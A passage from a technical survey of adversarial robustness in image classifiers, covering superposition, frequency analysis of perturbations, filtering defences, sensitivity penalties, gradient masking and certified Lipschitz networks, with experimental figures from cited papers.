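But widening the layer hardly made the transformers more robust. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, robust accuracy was 11.5% when the layer had two dimensions and 13.8% when it had ten, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. The wider network lost a larger share of its correct answers under attack. Stevinson and colleagues point out that a general loss of capacity cannot explain the vulnerability, since robust accuracy did not follow clean accuracy. The same figures show that overlap in the final layer is not the main reason these networks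 fail. Overlap in earlier layers could still contribute, but the researchers did not measure it.

They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, but they have not shown that it is necessary. Attackers exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and superposition may be the main weakness only when a network has little room for its features.

### Measuring superposition in larger networks

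Nobody knows the full list of features in a network trained on photographs, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activity by combining a few directions from a large dictionary. If those directions match the first network's features, researchers can use them to measure superposition indirectly.

Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18s that had learned to classify ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. When the autoencoders used the same number of directions per input, they reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. PGD attacks also increased the number of active directions in the last stage of a network from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks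 work by activating many overlapping features.

Shi and colleagues object that Gorton and Lewis did not rule out other reasons for the lower reconstruction error. For example, adversarial training may concentrate a layer's activity in fewer dimensions, which would make it easier to reconstruct whether or not features overlap.

The two changes occurred together in a language-model experiment. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training GPT-2 with and without attacks on its internal representations of the input words. The activity of the version trained with attacks was 2.65% easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct. On a task that required choosing the right name to complete a sentence, that version used 26% fewer autoencoder features, with almost the same accuracy. Its activity was also more concentrated in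 a few directions, according to a measure that does not use an autoencoder.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) found that adversarial training can increase superposition. The paper measures superposition by dividing the effective number of features by the number of units in the layer. It calculates the effective number of features with the formula used earlier for effective rank, except that pᵢ is now feature i's share of the autoencoder's total activity.

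On simple two-class tasks, adversarial training as much as doubled the number of features. On ten-class tasks, it reduced the number by up to 60%. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half their features, while some deep layers gained up to four times as many. The gain disappeared when the researchers reduced the network to a quarter of its width. They suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attack, while one without it has to drop features.

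This contradicts the idea that robustness always requires less superposition, although the evidence on both sides relies on autoencoders. Bereska and colleagues warn that changing an autoencoder's settings can change the feature count for the same network, so the count is more useful for comparisons than as a literal number of features. Gorton and Lewis also used a different dataset and measure, so the two sets of ResNet-18 results are not directly comparable.

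A more decisive experiment would reduce the overlap between features in a large network of fixed width and check whether the network became more robust without losing accuracy. Shi and colleagues point out that the strongest existing control instead removes overlap by adding dimensions.

### When gradient descent misses a robust solution

Having enough room for every feature does not guarantee robustness, because gradient descent may not use that room well. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They consider m examples with two possible labels. Each example is a d-dimensional vector with ℓ2 length √d, and any two are nearly at right angles, as random high-dimensional vectors usually are.

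A network with one hidden unit per example can classify these data robustly if each unit responds only near its own example. If no dot product between two examples exceeds d/2, this network withstands any input change of size up to √d/8. No network could do much better, because a change of order √d can turn one example into another.

The network that gradient descent finds can be less robust. Vardi and colleagues prove that if training fits all the examples, it approaches a network in which a change of order √(d/m) is enough to reverse the answer for every example. They assume very small steps, the cross-entropy loss or a similar one, and classes of comparable size. If m grows in proportion to d and the examples are almost exactly at right angles, the size of this change stays constant as d grows, while the robust network's tolerance grows as √d. The result holds for any number of hidden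 units.

The same change, with its sign flipped where needed, works for every example. It is proportional to the sum of y·x over the training set, which also determined the first training step in the earlier two-weight example. Because the change depends only on the data, it works on every such network, which may be another reason why attacks transfer.

An example with d = 10,000 shows the difference between the two kinds of network. Let there be 10,000 training examples, each with the value 100 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. Half have the label +1 and half have −1. Both of the following networks have one hidden unit per example, and the output is the total of the "+1" units minus the total of the "−1" units:

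- **Robust network.** Each unit computes ReLU(0.02 × its input − 1). It gives 1 for its own example, and its total before the ReLU is −1 for every other example. Another unit cannot switch on unless its input rises by more than 50, so no change smaller than 50 can reverse the answer.
- **Vulnerable network.** Each unit computes ReLU(0.01 × its input). It also gives 1 for its own example, but for every other example it is exactly at the point of switching on. An attacker can raise the inputs of all 5,000 opposing units by 0.04. Each unit then contributes 0.0004, for a total of 2, so the output goes from +1 to −1. The ℓ2 size of this change is only 0.04 × √5,000 ≈ 2.8.

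The vulnerable network is simpler in the sense that its sum of squared weights, including the constants, is about half that of the robust network. Cross-entropy training favours small weights, as in the max-margin solution described earlier. In a linear classifier, this maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest example, but in a network with a hidden layer it can reduce that distance.

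The theorem requires fewer training examples than the number of input dimensions, d. In experiments on random data, Vardi and colleagues found the same effect with up to d^1.5 examples. A single small change reversed the answers for at least 92% of the training set, and varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made little difference. But the labels were random, so the networks had no general rule to learn. The experiments show how a network fits individual points, and are weaker evidence about images that share features.

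The activation function also affects robustness. If each unit in the vulnerable network squared its ReLU output, the 5,000 contributions would add up to 0.0008 instead of 2, and the attack would fail. The shortest change that could reverse the answer would then be about 71. Changing the activation function can therefore make the same weights robust, but gradient descent might not find those weights.

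### Averaging over clusters

Images of one class often form several clusters. The class "bird", for example, includes swimming ducks and flying gulls. A network could learn a separate feature for each cluster, but Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent tends to make each hidden unit's weights an average of the centres of several clusters. They confirmed this in experiments on artificial data, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

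Averaging is an easy way to separate the training data. For example, if the data form 100 clusters, 50 per class, with centres at right angles to each other and at a distance of 100 from the origin, the network needs only one neuron per class. Each neuron's weights are the sum of its class's centres divided by 10,000, so it outputs 1 at every centre of its own class and 0 at every centre of the other class.

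An attacker can move an image slightly away from all 50 centres of its own class and slightly towards all 50 centres of the other class. Each movement has a small effect, but the two units add these effects together, so a total change of 10 is enough to reverse the answer at a cluster centre. With a separate unit for each cluster, set up as in the robust network above, no change smaller than 50 would be enough. Averaging makes the network more vulnerable when there are more clusters. With five clusters per class, the attacker needs a change of about 32.

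The averaging network is simpler in that it uses two input directions instead of 100 and has a much smaller total squared weight. Here simplicity reduces robustness, even though the network uses every feature. In the experiments of Shah and colleagues, networks were vulnerable because they used only one feature. Combining all the features would have made them more robust, because every input contained all the features and each feature added support for the correct answer. In the cluster example, an image contains only one of its class's 50 features. The other 49 add nothing to the image's score, but they give an attacker more ways to change that score.

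Li and colleagues also report that more detailed supervision can improve robustness. This fits the cluster example, since a network that had to name each cluster could not use the same average for all 50.

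## Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency, and does filtering stop them?

Some adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise that blurring or compressing an image can remove. Many researchers assumed this was true in general, because the perturbations often look like fine speckle. But the frequencies an attack uses depend on the data and the network, and an attacker who knows about a filter can use whatever passes through it. Filters are more useful against noise and other accidental disturbances.

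### The evidence for high-frequency attacks

Zifan Wang, Yilin Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, attacked 200 CIFAR-10 images with four methods, including PGD. They split each image into its component waves before and after the attack, and calculated for every wave

relative change = |strength after − strength before| / |strength before|.

All four attacks changed the middle and high frequencies most. In another test, the researchers removed one frequency at a time and measured how much the network's score for the class changed. Adversarially trained networks depended less on high frequencies than an ordinary network. The researchers concluded that networks are vulnerable because they rely on high frequencies.

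Relative change exaggerates an attack's effect at high frequencies, because photographs contain little fine detail. If an attack changes the strength of every wave by 0.1, a low-frequency wave of strength 10 changes by 1%, while a high-frequency wave of strength 0.1 changes by 100%. Yin and colleagues measured absolute strength instead, and found that PGD attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were spread about evenly over all frequencies. Such an attack has proportionally more fine detail than a photograph, but much of the attack is still coarse.

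Zifan Wang and colleagues also argue mathematically that low frequencies are harder to attack. They prove that the sum of the absolute pixel changes must be at least as large as the change in the image's zero-frequency component. But the same bound holds for every frequency, because each component is a sum of pixel values multiplied by factors of size 1. The bound therefore doesn't show that low frequencies are harder to attack than high ones.

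### Fourier heat maps

Yin and colleagues' test, described in the first section, adds one wave pattern at a time, and a Fourier heat map shows the results. The colour of each point gives the network's error rate for one wave, with the lowest frequencies in the centre. For CIFAR-10, the waves had an ℓ2 norm of 4. The waves are not tailored to the network, so the map measures sensitivity to fixed patterns, not to the worst possible change.

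As on ImageNet, the ordinary network handled perturbations well only at the lowest frequencies. A network trained on images with random noise and an adversarially trained one both handled high-frequency perturbations much better than the ordinary network, but did worse at the very lowest frequencies. With random noise only at those lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the others.

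The same trade-off appeared with more realistic disturbances. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five severity levels for each disturbance. AutoAugment is a learned mixture of image alterations used during training.

| Training | Clean | Grainy noise | Blur | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.3% | 67.7% | 72.7% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| With random noise | 93.7% | 92.3% | 79.1% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
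| Adversarial | 87.3% | 82.8% | 82.1% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| With a low-pass filter on the input | 92.4% | 74.5% | 89.3% | 81.9% | 69.2% |
| With AutoAugment | 96.9% | 78.3% | 88.4% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

Noise and blur mainly affect high frequencies, relative to a photograph's content, while fog and low contrast mainly affect low ones. A network that has learned to ignore fine detail relies more on coarse content, so it does worse when fog disturbs that content.

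Training on low-frequency noise did not make a network more accurate in fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network with noise that matched fog's average strength at every frequency. The network tolerated low-frequency waves better than an ordinary one, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, which carry most of the information in a photograph.

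### Attacks on different datasets and networks

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, calculated which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a network's output. For ordinary networks, high frequencies had the most effect on CIFAR-10, but low to middle frequencies did on ImageNet and its smaller version, TinyImageNet. The result was similar with another architecture. It also held when they shrank the larger images, so image size alone does not explain the difference.

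They also trained networks with part of the frequency range missing. Removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Networks thus depend on coarse content much more on some datasets than on others, and attacks use lower frequencies on the datasets where they depend on it more. Adversarial training moved attacks from high to low frequencies on CIFAR-10, as Zifan Wang and colleagues' results would suggest, but on the other two datasets the attacks were already at lower frequencies before adversarial training.

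Which frequencies are harmful may also depend on the architecture. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples caused the errors in convolutional networks, while low and middle frequencies were particularly effective against transformers. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that an ordinary ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

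An attacker can also choose low frequencies. In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) restricted an attack on ImageNet pictures to the lowest eighth of frequencies in each direction. This left 2,352 adjustable numbers instead of 150,528, but the attack still succeeded on every image. The average squared change was 2.5 times as large as without the restriction, so the typical pixel change was about 1.6 times as large. With 147 adjustable numbers, the attack succeeded 56% of the time.

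Restricting changes to low frequencies helps an attacker who can only submit images and see the model's outputs. Such an attacker has to try random changes, and low-frequency ones succeed more often, so the attack needed about a quarter as many attempts. It also got past JPEG compression without the attacker knowing the defence was there.

*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested leading defences from a 2017 competition on ImageNet. These defences placed a filter or another image transformation in front of an adversarially trained network. Low-frequency attacks fooled the defended networks about as often as undefended ones, and the winning defence's trained denoiser gave no additional protection against them. Attacks restricted to middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies worked less well, so the low-frequency attacks' advantage did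 not come simply from having fewer numbers to adjust.

The changes in that experiment were visible because the competition allowed changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, four times the usual ImageNet limit. Maiya and colleagues found that low-frequency changes to larger images can be imperceptible. The advantage of low-frequency changes did not carry over to CIFAR-10, whose tiny images have a much narrower range of frequencies.

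### Why an attack moves to another band

An attack uses the frequencies to which the network responds. In a linear classifier, the most damaging ℓ2 change is proportional to the weights, so the attack and the weights have the same mix of frequencies. Suppose the high-frequency part of the weights has length 4 and the low-frequency part has length 3. The two parts are at right angles, because waves of different frequencies always are. The best attack of size 1 puts 0.8 into the high frequencies and 0.6 into the low ones, and lowers the score by

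4 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 5.

If a filter removes the high frequencies, the same attack lowers the score by only 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A test that reuses old adversarial examples would therefore make the filter look very effective. But an attacker who knows about the filter will put the whole budget into the low frequencies and lower the score by 3. The filter may also have reduced the correct class's lead on clean images, leaving the attacker less to overcome. Retraining the classifier on filtered images can increase its low-frequency weights to replace the lost information, which makes it more vulnerable.

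Attacks on a deep network follow the gradient, which plays the role that the weights play in a linear model. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images that contained only frequencies up to about 8 cycles. It classified 92.0% of unfiltered images correctly, but only 0.05% under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The attack's perturbations were concentrated in the low frequencies that the training images contained.

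An adversarially trained ResNet-18 also relied mainly on low frequencies, but its accuracy was 51.7% under the same attack and 82.0% on clean images. Relying on low frequencies is therefore not enough to make a network robust. Shao and colleagues likewise separate robustness from frequency reliance in networks trained with brain activity data.

Newer models are also vulnerable to both low- and high-frequency perturbations. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacked vision-language models with PGD restricted to low frequencies, restricted to high frequencies, or unrestricted. All three attacks were highly effective with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

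### Blurring and compressing the input

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) tested five ways of altering an image before classification, including JPEG compression and reducing each colour value to 3 bits. JPEG stores an image as wave patterns and rounds off their strengths, which removes much of the faint fine detail. The most effective transformation kept a ResNet-50's accuracy above 60% against attackers who had not adapted to the defence.

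*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adapted the attack to get around these transformations. The rounding in compression has no useful gradient, so the attacker compresses the image when computing the network's output but calculates the gradient as if compression had left the image unchanged. For transformations that involve random choices, the attacker also averages the gradient over many of them. Accuracy with the strongest transformation fell to 0%, even when perturbations were limited to the smallest size in the original tests.

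### Building the preference into the network

Other remedies change the network or its training. Haohan Wang and colleagues had found that networks can classify some images from nearly invisible detail. They also noticed that adversarially trained networks have smoother first-layer filters. A filter with smoothly varying weights responds little to high frequencies, so they smoothed the first-layer filters of a trained network by adding to each weight ρ times the sum of its eight neighbours. With ρ = 1, away from the filter's edges, this multiplies a uniform pattern of weights by nine and leaves a checkerboard pattern unchanged.

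In *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization*, Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues (2023) encouraged CNNs to learn lower-frequency filters during training. They wrote each filter as a sum of cosine patterns, nine for a 3 × 3 filter, and penalised the weights of the highest-frequency patterns. By default, they applied the penalty to the first third of the layers.

Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, combined adversarial training with a module that operates inside the network. The module splits a layer's values into a low-frequency part L and a high-frequency part H, and passes on

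αL + (1 − α)H,

where training sets α between 0.5 and 1. The network can therefore give fine detail less weight without discarding it at the input, which in earlier work had reduced clean accuracy by 4 to 5 points.

Huang and colleagues proposed spectral alignment, which adds a penalty to adversarial training for differences between the Fourier transforms of the network's outputs on a clean image and on its attacked version. These outputs are class scores, so their "frequencies" depend on the arbitrary order of the classes and are unrelated to image frequency. Because the Fourier transform is linear, the penalty is another way to measure the difference between the two sets of scores. Any benefit probably comes from keeping the scores similar.

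The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy without and with each remedy. Each attack targeted the modified network, so the attacker knew the defence. The networks and attacks differ between rows, so figures can be compared only within a row.

| Remedy | Attack (ℓ∞ budget) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on low-pass images | PGD (8/255) | 94.4% → 92.0% | 0.0% → 0.05% |
| Smoothing first-layer filters, ρ = 1 | PGD (0.03, about 8/255) | 85.6% → 63.1% | 0.3% → 8.6% |
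| Penalty on high-frequency filters | AutoAttack (1/255) | 91.3% → 90.5% | 10.8% → 29.1% |
| Frequency module with adversarial training | AutoAttack (8/255) | 85.1% → 82.9% | 47.4% → 49.3% |
| Spectral alignment with adversarial training | AutoAttack (8/255) | 82.0% → 80.0% | 48.2% → 50.0% |

Smoothing lowered clean accuracy by over 20 points and gave little protection. It also lowered an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy at this budget from 40.3% to 33.7%. Haohan Wang and colleagues acknowledge that smooth filters do not always make a network robust, even though robust networks tend to have them.

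The filter penalty worked much better, but the attack had only one-eighth of the standard budget. On TinyImageNet, where attacks use lower frequencies, the penalty raised robust accuracy only from 9.6% to 10.4%. On ImageNet, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to zero even at a budget of 1/255. Combining the penalty with adversarial training helped more there, raising clean accuracy from 56.9% to 58.1% and robust accuracy from 22.3% to 24.3% at a budget of 4/255.

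Both remaining methods improved on adversarial training by about two points. Huang and colleagues processed the clean images with an average of the network's earlier weights, which kept nearly all the clean accuracy (81.7%) with a similar gain in robustness. Bu and colleagues found that weighting mostly low frequencies (α fixed at 0.9) instead of mostly high ones (α fixed at 0.1) raised accuracy under PGD only slightly, from 53.2% to 54.2%.

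### Accidental anomalies and adaptive attackers

Filtering works better against accidental anomalies because their frequencies do not depend on the filter. If a faulty sensor adds stripes at 14 cycles per image, a filter that keeps only frequencies up to 7 removes them. Yin and colleagues' low-pass filter raised average CIFAR-10 accuracy from 77.3% to 83.0% across 15 kinds of disturbance, including those in the earlier table. Lukasik and colleagues' filter penalty raised that average from 68.0% to 74.1% on a smaller network.

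Filtering can do more harm on more detailed photographs. In Yin and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a low-pass filter raised average accuracy on disturbed images only from 50.9% to 52.4%, while accuracy fell from 76.2% to 70.8% on clean images and from 57.2% to 40.3% in fog. A filter is therefore a reasonable choice when the expected disturbance is mostly fine-grained and the task does not depend on fine detail. When the disturbances are more varied, training on images altered in varied ways may work better. Training with AutoAugment gave an average accuracy of 86.1% on the disturbed CIFAR-10 images and improved accuracy on fog and low contrast as well as on noise, even with its brightness and contrast alterations removed.

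An attacker can change the type of attack as well as its frequency. *TaFD* (2026) finds that attacks that keep pixel changes within a budget occupy different frequency bands from attacks that shift an image's colours. It also notes that training against one kind of attack can make a network more vulnerable to another. *Frame the adversary* (2026) builds attacks from structured patterns that combine position and frequency, and reports that they can be highly effective even against adversarially trained networks.

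## Does penalising a network's sensitivity protect it from attack?

An attacker can get past a filter by using the frequencies it lets through. A limit on how fast the network's scores can change as its input changes would work against every pattern of perturbation. Simplicity here means smoothness, where a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output.

### From a gap to a guarantee

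Suppose a network's highest score for an image exceeds its second-highest by g, and the highest score's lead over any other changes by at most L per unit of ℓ2 change in the image. A perturbation of ℓ2 size r then leaves a lead of at least g − Lr, so the margin guarantee from the first section is that no perturbation smaller than g/L can change the label.

Sometimes we know K, the Lipschitz constant of the whole list of scores. One score can fall while another rises, so the lead can shrink up to √2 times as fast as the whole list changes. The guaranteed distance is then g/(√2K).

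*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a gap of 10.2, but an ℓ2 change of about 0.07 reduces it to zero, an average fall of about 146 per unit of change. The other network has K = 1 by design and is guaranteed to keep its answer under any ℓ2 change smaller than 0.24, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.24 × √2 ≈ 0.34. It withstands changes more than three times as large with a gap 30 times smaller.

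Shrinking all the scores by the same factor does not protect a network. Dividing the ResNet-56's scores by 100 would divide both its gap and its slope by 100, so the same attack would succeed. Reducing the slope helps only when it falls by a larger factor than the gap, so a penalty on sensitivity needs to be combined with a loss that rewards large gaps.

### Formulas and costs

The methods range from limiting the size of the weights to limiting the slope of the whole function. In the table, W is one layer's weight matrix, and σ(W) is its largest singular value, or spectral norm, which is the most the layer can magnify a change in its input. J(x) is the input–output Jacobian, a matrix of how fast each score changes with each pixel value. It has 10 × 3,072 entries for a CIFAR-10 image. ‖J(x)‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J(x).

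| Method | Added to the loss | Extra cost in training |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | λ‖θ‖² | almost none |
| Layer-wise spectral penalty | (λ/2) × sum of σ(W)² over the layers | a few multiplications by each W per update |
| Jacobian penalty | λ × √(sum of ‖J(x)‖_F² over the images) | the gradient of every score, or an estimate from random combinations of scores |
| Data-dependent spectral penalty | (λ/2) × average of σ(J(x))² | about as much as adversarial training with PGD |
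| Curvature penalty | λ × average of ‖∇L(x + hv) − ∇L(x)‖² | at least one more gradient per image |
| Built-in Lipschitz limit | nothing, because the layers themselves enforce it | depends on the design |

### Penalties on the weights

Weight decay is the least direct way to penalise sensitivity. It penalises the sum of a matrix's squared weights, which equals the sum of its squared singular values. This sum is 100 for a layer that magnifies one direction tenfold and erases all the others, and also for a layer that passes on 100 directions at their original size. Weight decay therefore penalises the two layers equally, although the first is much more useful to an attacker. The spectral norm, which is the largest singular value, is 10 for the first layer and 1 for the second.

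The power method estimates the spectral norm with little computation. It starts with a random vector, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most. Because the weights change only slightly with each update, one round per update is usually enough.

Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives an upper limit on K, but the product can be far larger than K. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so K is 1, but the product of their spectral norms is 4. With ten such pairs, K is still 1, but the product is about a million.

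In *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) tested the layer-wise penalty on CIFAR-10, making it strong enough to lower clean accuracy to that of an adversarially trained network. Even at that strength, the penalty barely changed the Jacobian's singular values and did not make the network substantially more robust. Using ten rounds of the power method instead of one made no difference.

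They argue that the penalty limits the slope everywhere, including in parts of the input space that contain no images. Suppose two classes lie a distance of 1 apart, and the lead is +1 throughout one class and −1 throughout the other. If the lead changes only in the middle tenth of the space between them, the slope there is 2/0.1 = 20, so the global guarantee is only 1/20 = 0.05, even though the real margin at the edge of each class is 0.5, the best possible. The penalty may also have done so little because their networks used batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values and can therefore undo a reduction in the weights before it.

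Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, got better results by leaving the last layer out of the penalty. Shrinking the last layer mainly shrinks all the scores together, which doesn't make the network more robust. In a small test with two inputs, penalising all layers mostly shrank the scores and barely moved the decision boundary, while leaving out the last layer widened the margins.

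The difference was smaller in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Both versions improved accuracy and increased the average size of the smallest successful attack, and the new one may have done slightly better. Most of the gain came from images that had been close to a boundary. Yang and colleagues also pretrained networks on ImageNet and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. Using the penalty during pretraining made the final network considerably more robust, with accuracy still at 96%, though the gain was small when pretraining used no labels. Adding a penalty during fine-tuning usually made the network less robust.

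These tests used a black-box attack, in which the attacker sees only the network's answers. Roth and colleagues gave the attacker the network's gradients, which may explain part of the disagreement.

### Penalties on the Jacobian

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the slope of the whole network at the training images. They show that, if the network is close to linear around an image, the smallest successful attack has a size of at least

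g / (√2 × ‖J(x)‖_F).

They first trained each network normally and then continued with the penalty, which gave better accuracy than using it from the start. They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the boundary between classes as flat and steps towards it. On CIFAR-10, the average change needed to alter the network's prediction was 1.21% of the image's ℓ2 norm for the ordinary network and 3.42% with the penalty. Adding attacked images to the training set as well raised this to 6.03%. Accuracy on unaltered images stayed between 88% and 90%.

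The penalty probably reduced the slope partly by just rescaling the scores. On MNIST, it divided the average Jacobian norm by 4.4, but the input change DeepFool needed grew by a factor of only 1.7. If the linear approximation is roughly right, the gaps between scores must have shrunk too.

The comparison with adversarial training is also weak because the version used was a poor one. Adding attacked images without the penalty raised the CIFAR-10 figure only from 1.21% to 1.23%. Jakubovitz and Giryes also tested their networks against two other attacks, the single-step method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy and one that alters a single pixel at a time, but not against PGD.

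Roth and colleagues replaced the layer-wise penalty with one on σ(J(x)), the largest factor by which the network magnifies a small change to a particular training image. They calculated it by applying the power method to the whole network. Each round of the method does almost the same thing as a step of PGD. It passes a small change forward to find its effect on the scores, then passes that effect backward to find which pixels influence it most.

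They prove that adversarial training and the data-dependent penalty are equivalent under three conditions. The attack's budget must be so small that the network is linear within it, the attack must take very large steps before each projection, and it must maximise the distance between the clean and attacked scores instead of the usual loss. In their experiments, the two methods reduced the Jacobian's singular values by similar amounts, and the resulting networks were equally robust to ten-step attacks and to attacks with more steps.

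We can therefore understand adversarial training as a smoothness penalty near the training images. This may also explain why training on single-step attacks protects poorly against PGD, since one round of the power method rarely finds the most sensitive direction.

### Curvature

A Jacobian penalty measures the slope at the image itself, but the attacker moves away from it. Suppose the lead has a slope of at most s at the image, and that slope changes by at most c for each unit of distance. After a change of size r, the lead is still at least

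g − sr − cr²/2.

When g = 2 and s = 2, the label is safe up to a distance of 1 if there is no curvature, but is guaranteed to be safe only up to about 0.36 if c = 20.

Calculating the full curvature for a CIFAR-10 image requires a matrix of 3,072 × 3,072 numbers. A curvature penalty can instead compare the gradient of the loss at the image with the gradient a short distance h away in some direction v, as in the table above. This limits the curvature only in the directions tested.

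Jakubovitz and Giryes argue that their Jacobian penalty also limits curvature. They approximate the second derivatives of each score by products of its first derivatives. This can be only a rough approximation for a ReLU network, where the second derivatives are zero within each linear region and the function bends only at the boundaries between regions.

Roth and colleagues provide better evidence that penalising the slope can also reduce bending. They measured how far each network departed from a linear function as the input moved away from an image. Networks trained with attacks or with the data-dependent penalty stayed close to linear out to about the distance used in training. By contrast, the ordinary network's largest singular value rose sharply near the image.

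### When protection is only apparent

In *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks*, Johansson, Engsner and colleagues (2022) found it misleading to explain Jacobian penalties, as is common, as enlarging the region around each image in which the label stays the same. They compared weight decay, the layer-wise penalty and two Jacobian penalties on two datasets of small grey images, FashionMNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (Japanese characters). They attacked the networks with two versions of PGD and with Square, a random search that does not use gradients.

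None of the penalties was best against every attack on both datasets. On KMNIST, all the methods had regions of similar size but differed in accuracy under attack, and weight decay protected poorly despite its large regions.

The way they measured the regions may explain this. They tried random points at increasing distances from each image until one received a different label, which can greatly overestimate the distance to the nearest boundary. These images have 784 dimensions, so a flat boundary at a distance of 1 is typically about √784 = 28 away in a random direction. Johansson and colleagues suggest that the shape of the loss also matters, because large, smoothly varying gradients make an adversarial example easier to find.

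Conversely, a defence can make adversarial examples harder to find without removing them, by hiding the gradients that the attack needs. Suppose a network's lead stays at 2 up to a distance of 0.1 from an image and then drops to −2 within the next 0.01. The slope at the image is zero, so the Jacobian penalty is satisfied and a single-step attack has no direction to follow, but the margin is still little more than 0.1.

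Very large scores can hide gradients too. With two classes whose scores differ by 10, the wrong class has a probability of about 0.00005, which still gives a usable gradient. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves every margin unchanged but reduces that probability to e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which a computer normally rounds to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD never moves from its starting point. Rounding and random transformations, like those that failed in the previous section, hide gradients in other ways.

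An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defence. For example, the attacker can directly increase the wrong class's score relative to the correct class's instead of using the loss, or ignore a rounding step when calculating the gradient. If an attack that doesn't use gradients works better than one that does, a likely reason is that the defence hides the gradients.

AutoAttack includes some of these precautions by default. It combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, a search for the nearest boundary, and Square. One of the PGD versions uses a ratio of score differences as its loss, which doesn't change when all the scores are multiplied by a constant.

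*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, provides a public ranking of defences based on AutoAttack. In one of its examples, an adversarially trained network classified 58% of 50 images correctly under simple PGD, but 52% under two of AutoAttack's four parts. The ranking excludes defences that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation when classifying, since these often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. Croce and colleagues also invite adaptive attacks and aim to show the lowest accuracy any attack has achieved.

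### Networks with a built-in limit

A mathematical guarantee holds whichever attack is used. Researchers usually obtain one by building every layer so that it cannot magnify a change in its input. A layer that computes Wx + b satisfies this if σ(W) is at most 1, and a chain of such layers has K ≤ 1.

Dividing W by its spectral norm is enough, but it also shrinks the directions that W did not magnify, so the useful differences between images fade from layer to layer. Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which satisfy WᵀW = I and preserve the length of every change. One method sets

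W = exp(θ − θᵀ),

where exp is the matrix exponential. The result is orthogonal for any square matrix θ, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust θ freely.

Brau and colleagues point out that a network limited to K = 1 gives guarantees close to zero unless training also enlarges g, the correct score's lead over the next highest. One suitable loss is max(0, √2ε − g), which is zero only when the guarantee reaches the chosen distance ε. In the earlier example of two classes a distance of 1 apart, such a loss favours a lead that changes steadily across the whole space between them. The slope is then 2, and the guarantee is the full 0.5.

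Checking a guarantee takes one ordinary pass through the network, but training has required a lot of computation. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) reduced this computation by moving the weights directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, which adds at most five matrix multiplications to each update. They replaced convolutions with one-position shifts, which also preserve length, and scaled the design to two billion weights.

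Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change within a given distance will alter the classification. At an ℓ2 distance of 36/255 (about 0.14) on CIFAR-10, a 2021 design reached 61.4%, and LipNeXt, trained partly on computer-generated images, reaches 81.7%. On ImageNet, LipNeXt reaches 41.2% at the same distance and 22.4% at a distance of 1.

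Standard transformers do not fit this approach. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so the slope has no upper limit, just as the slope of x² grows without end. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with guarantees comparable to those of convolutional networks.

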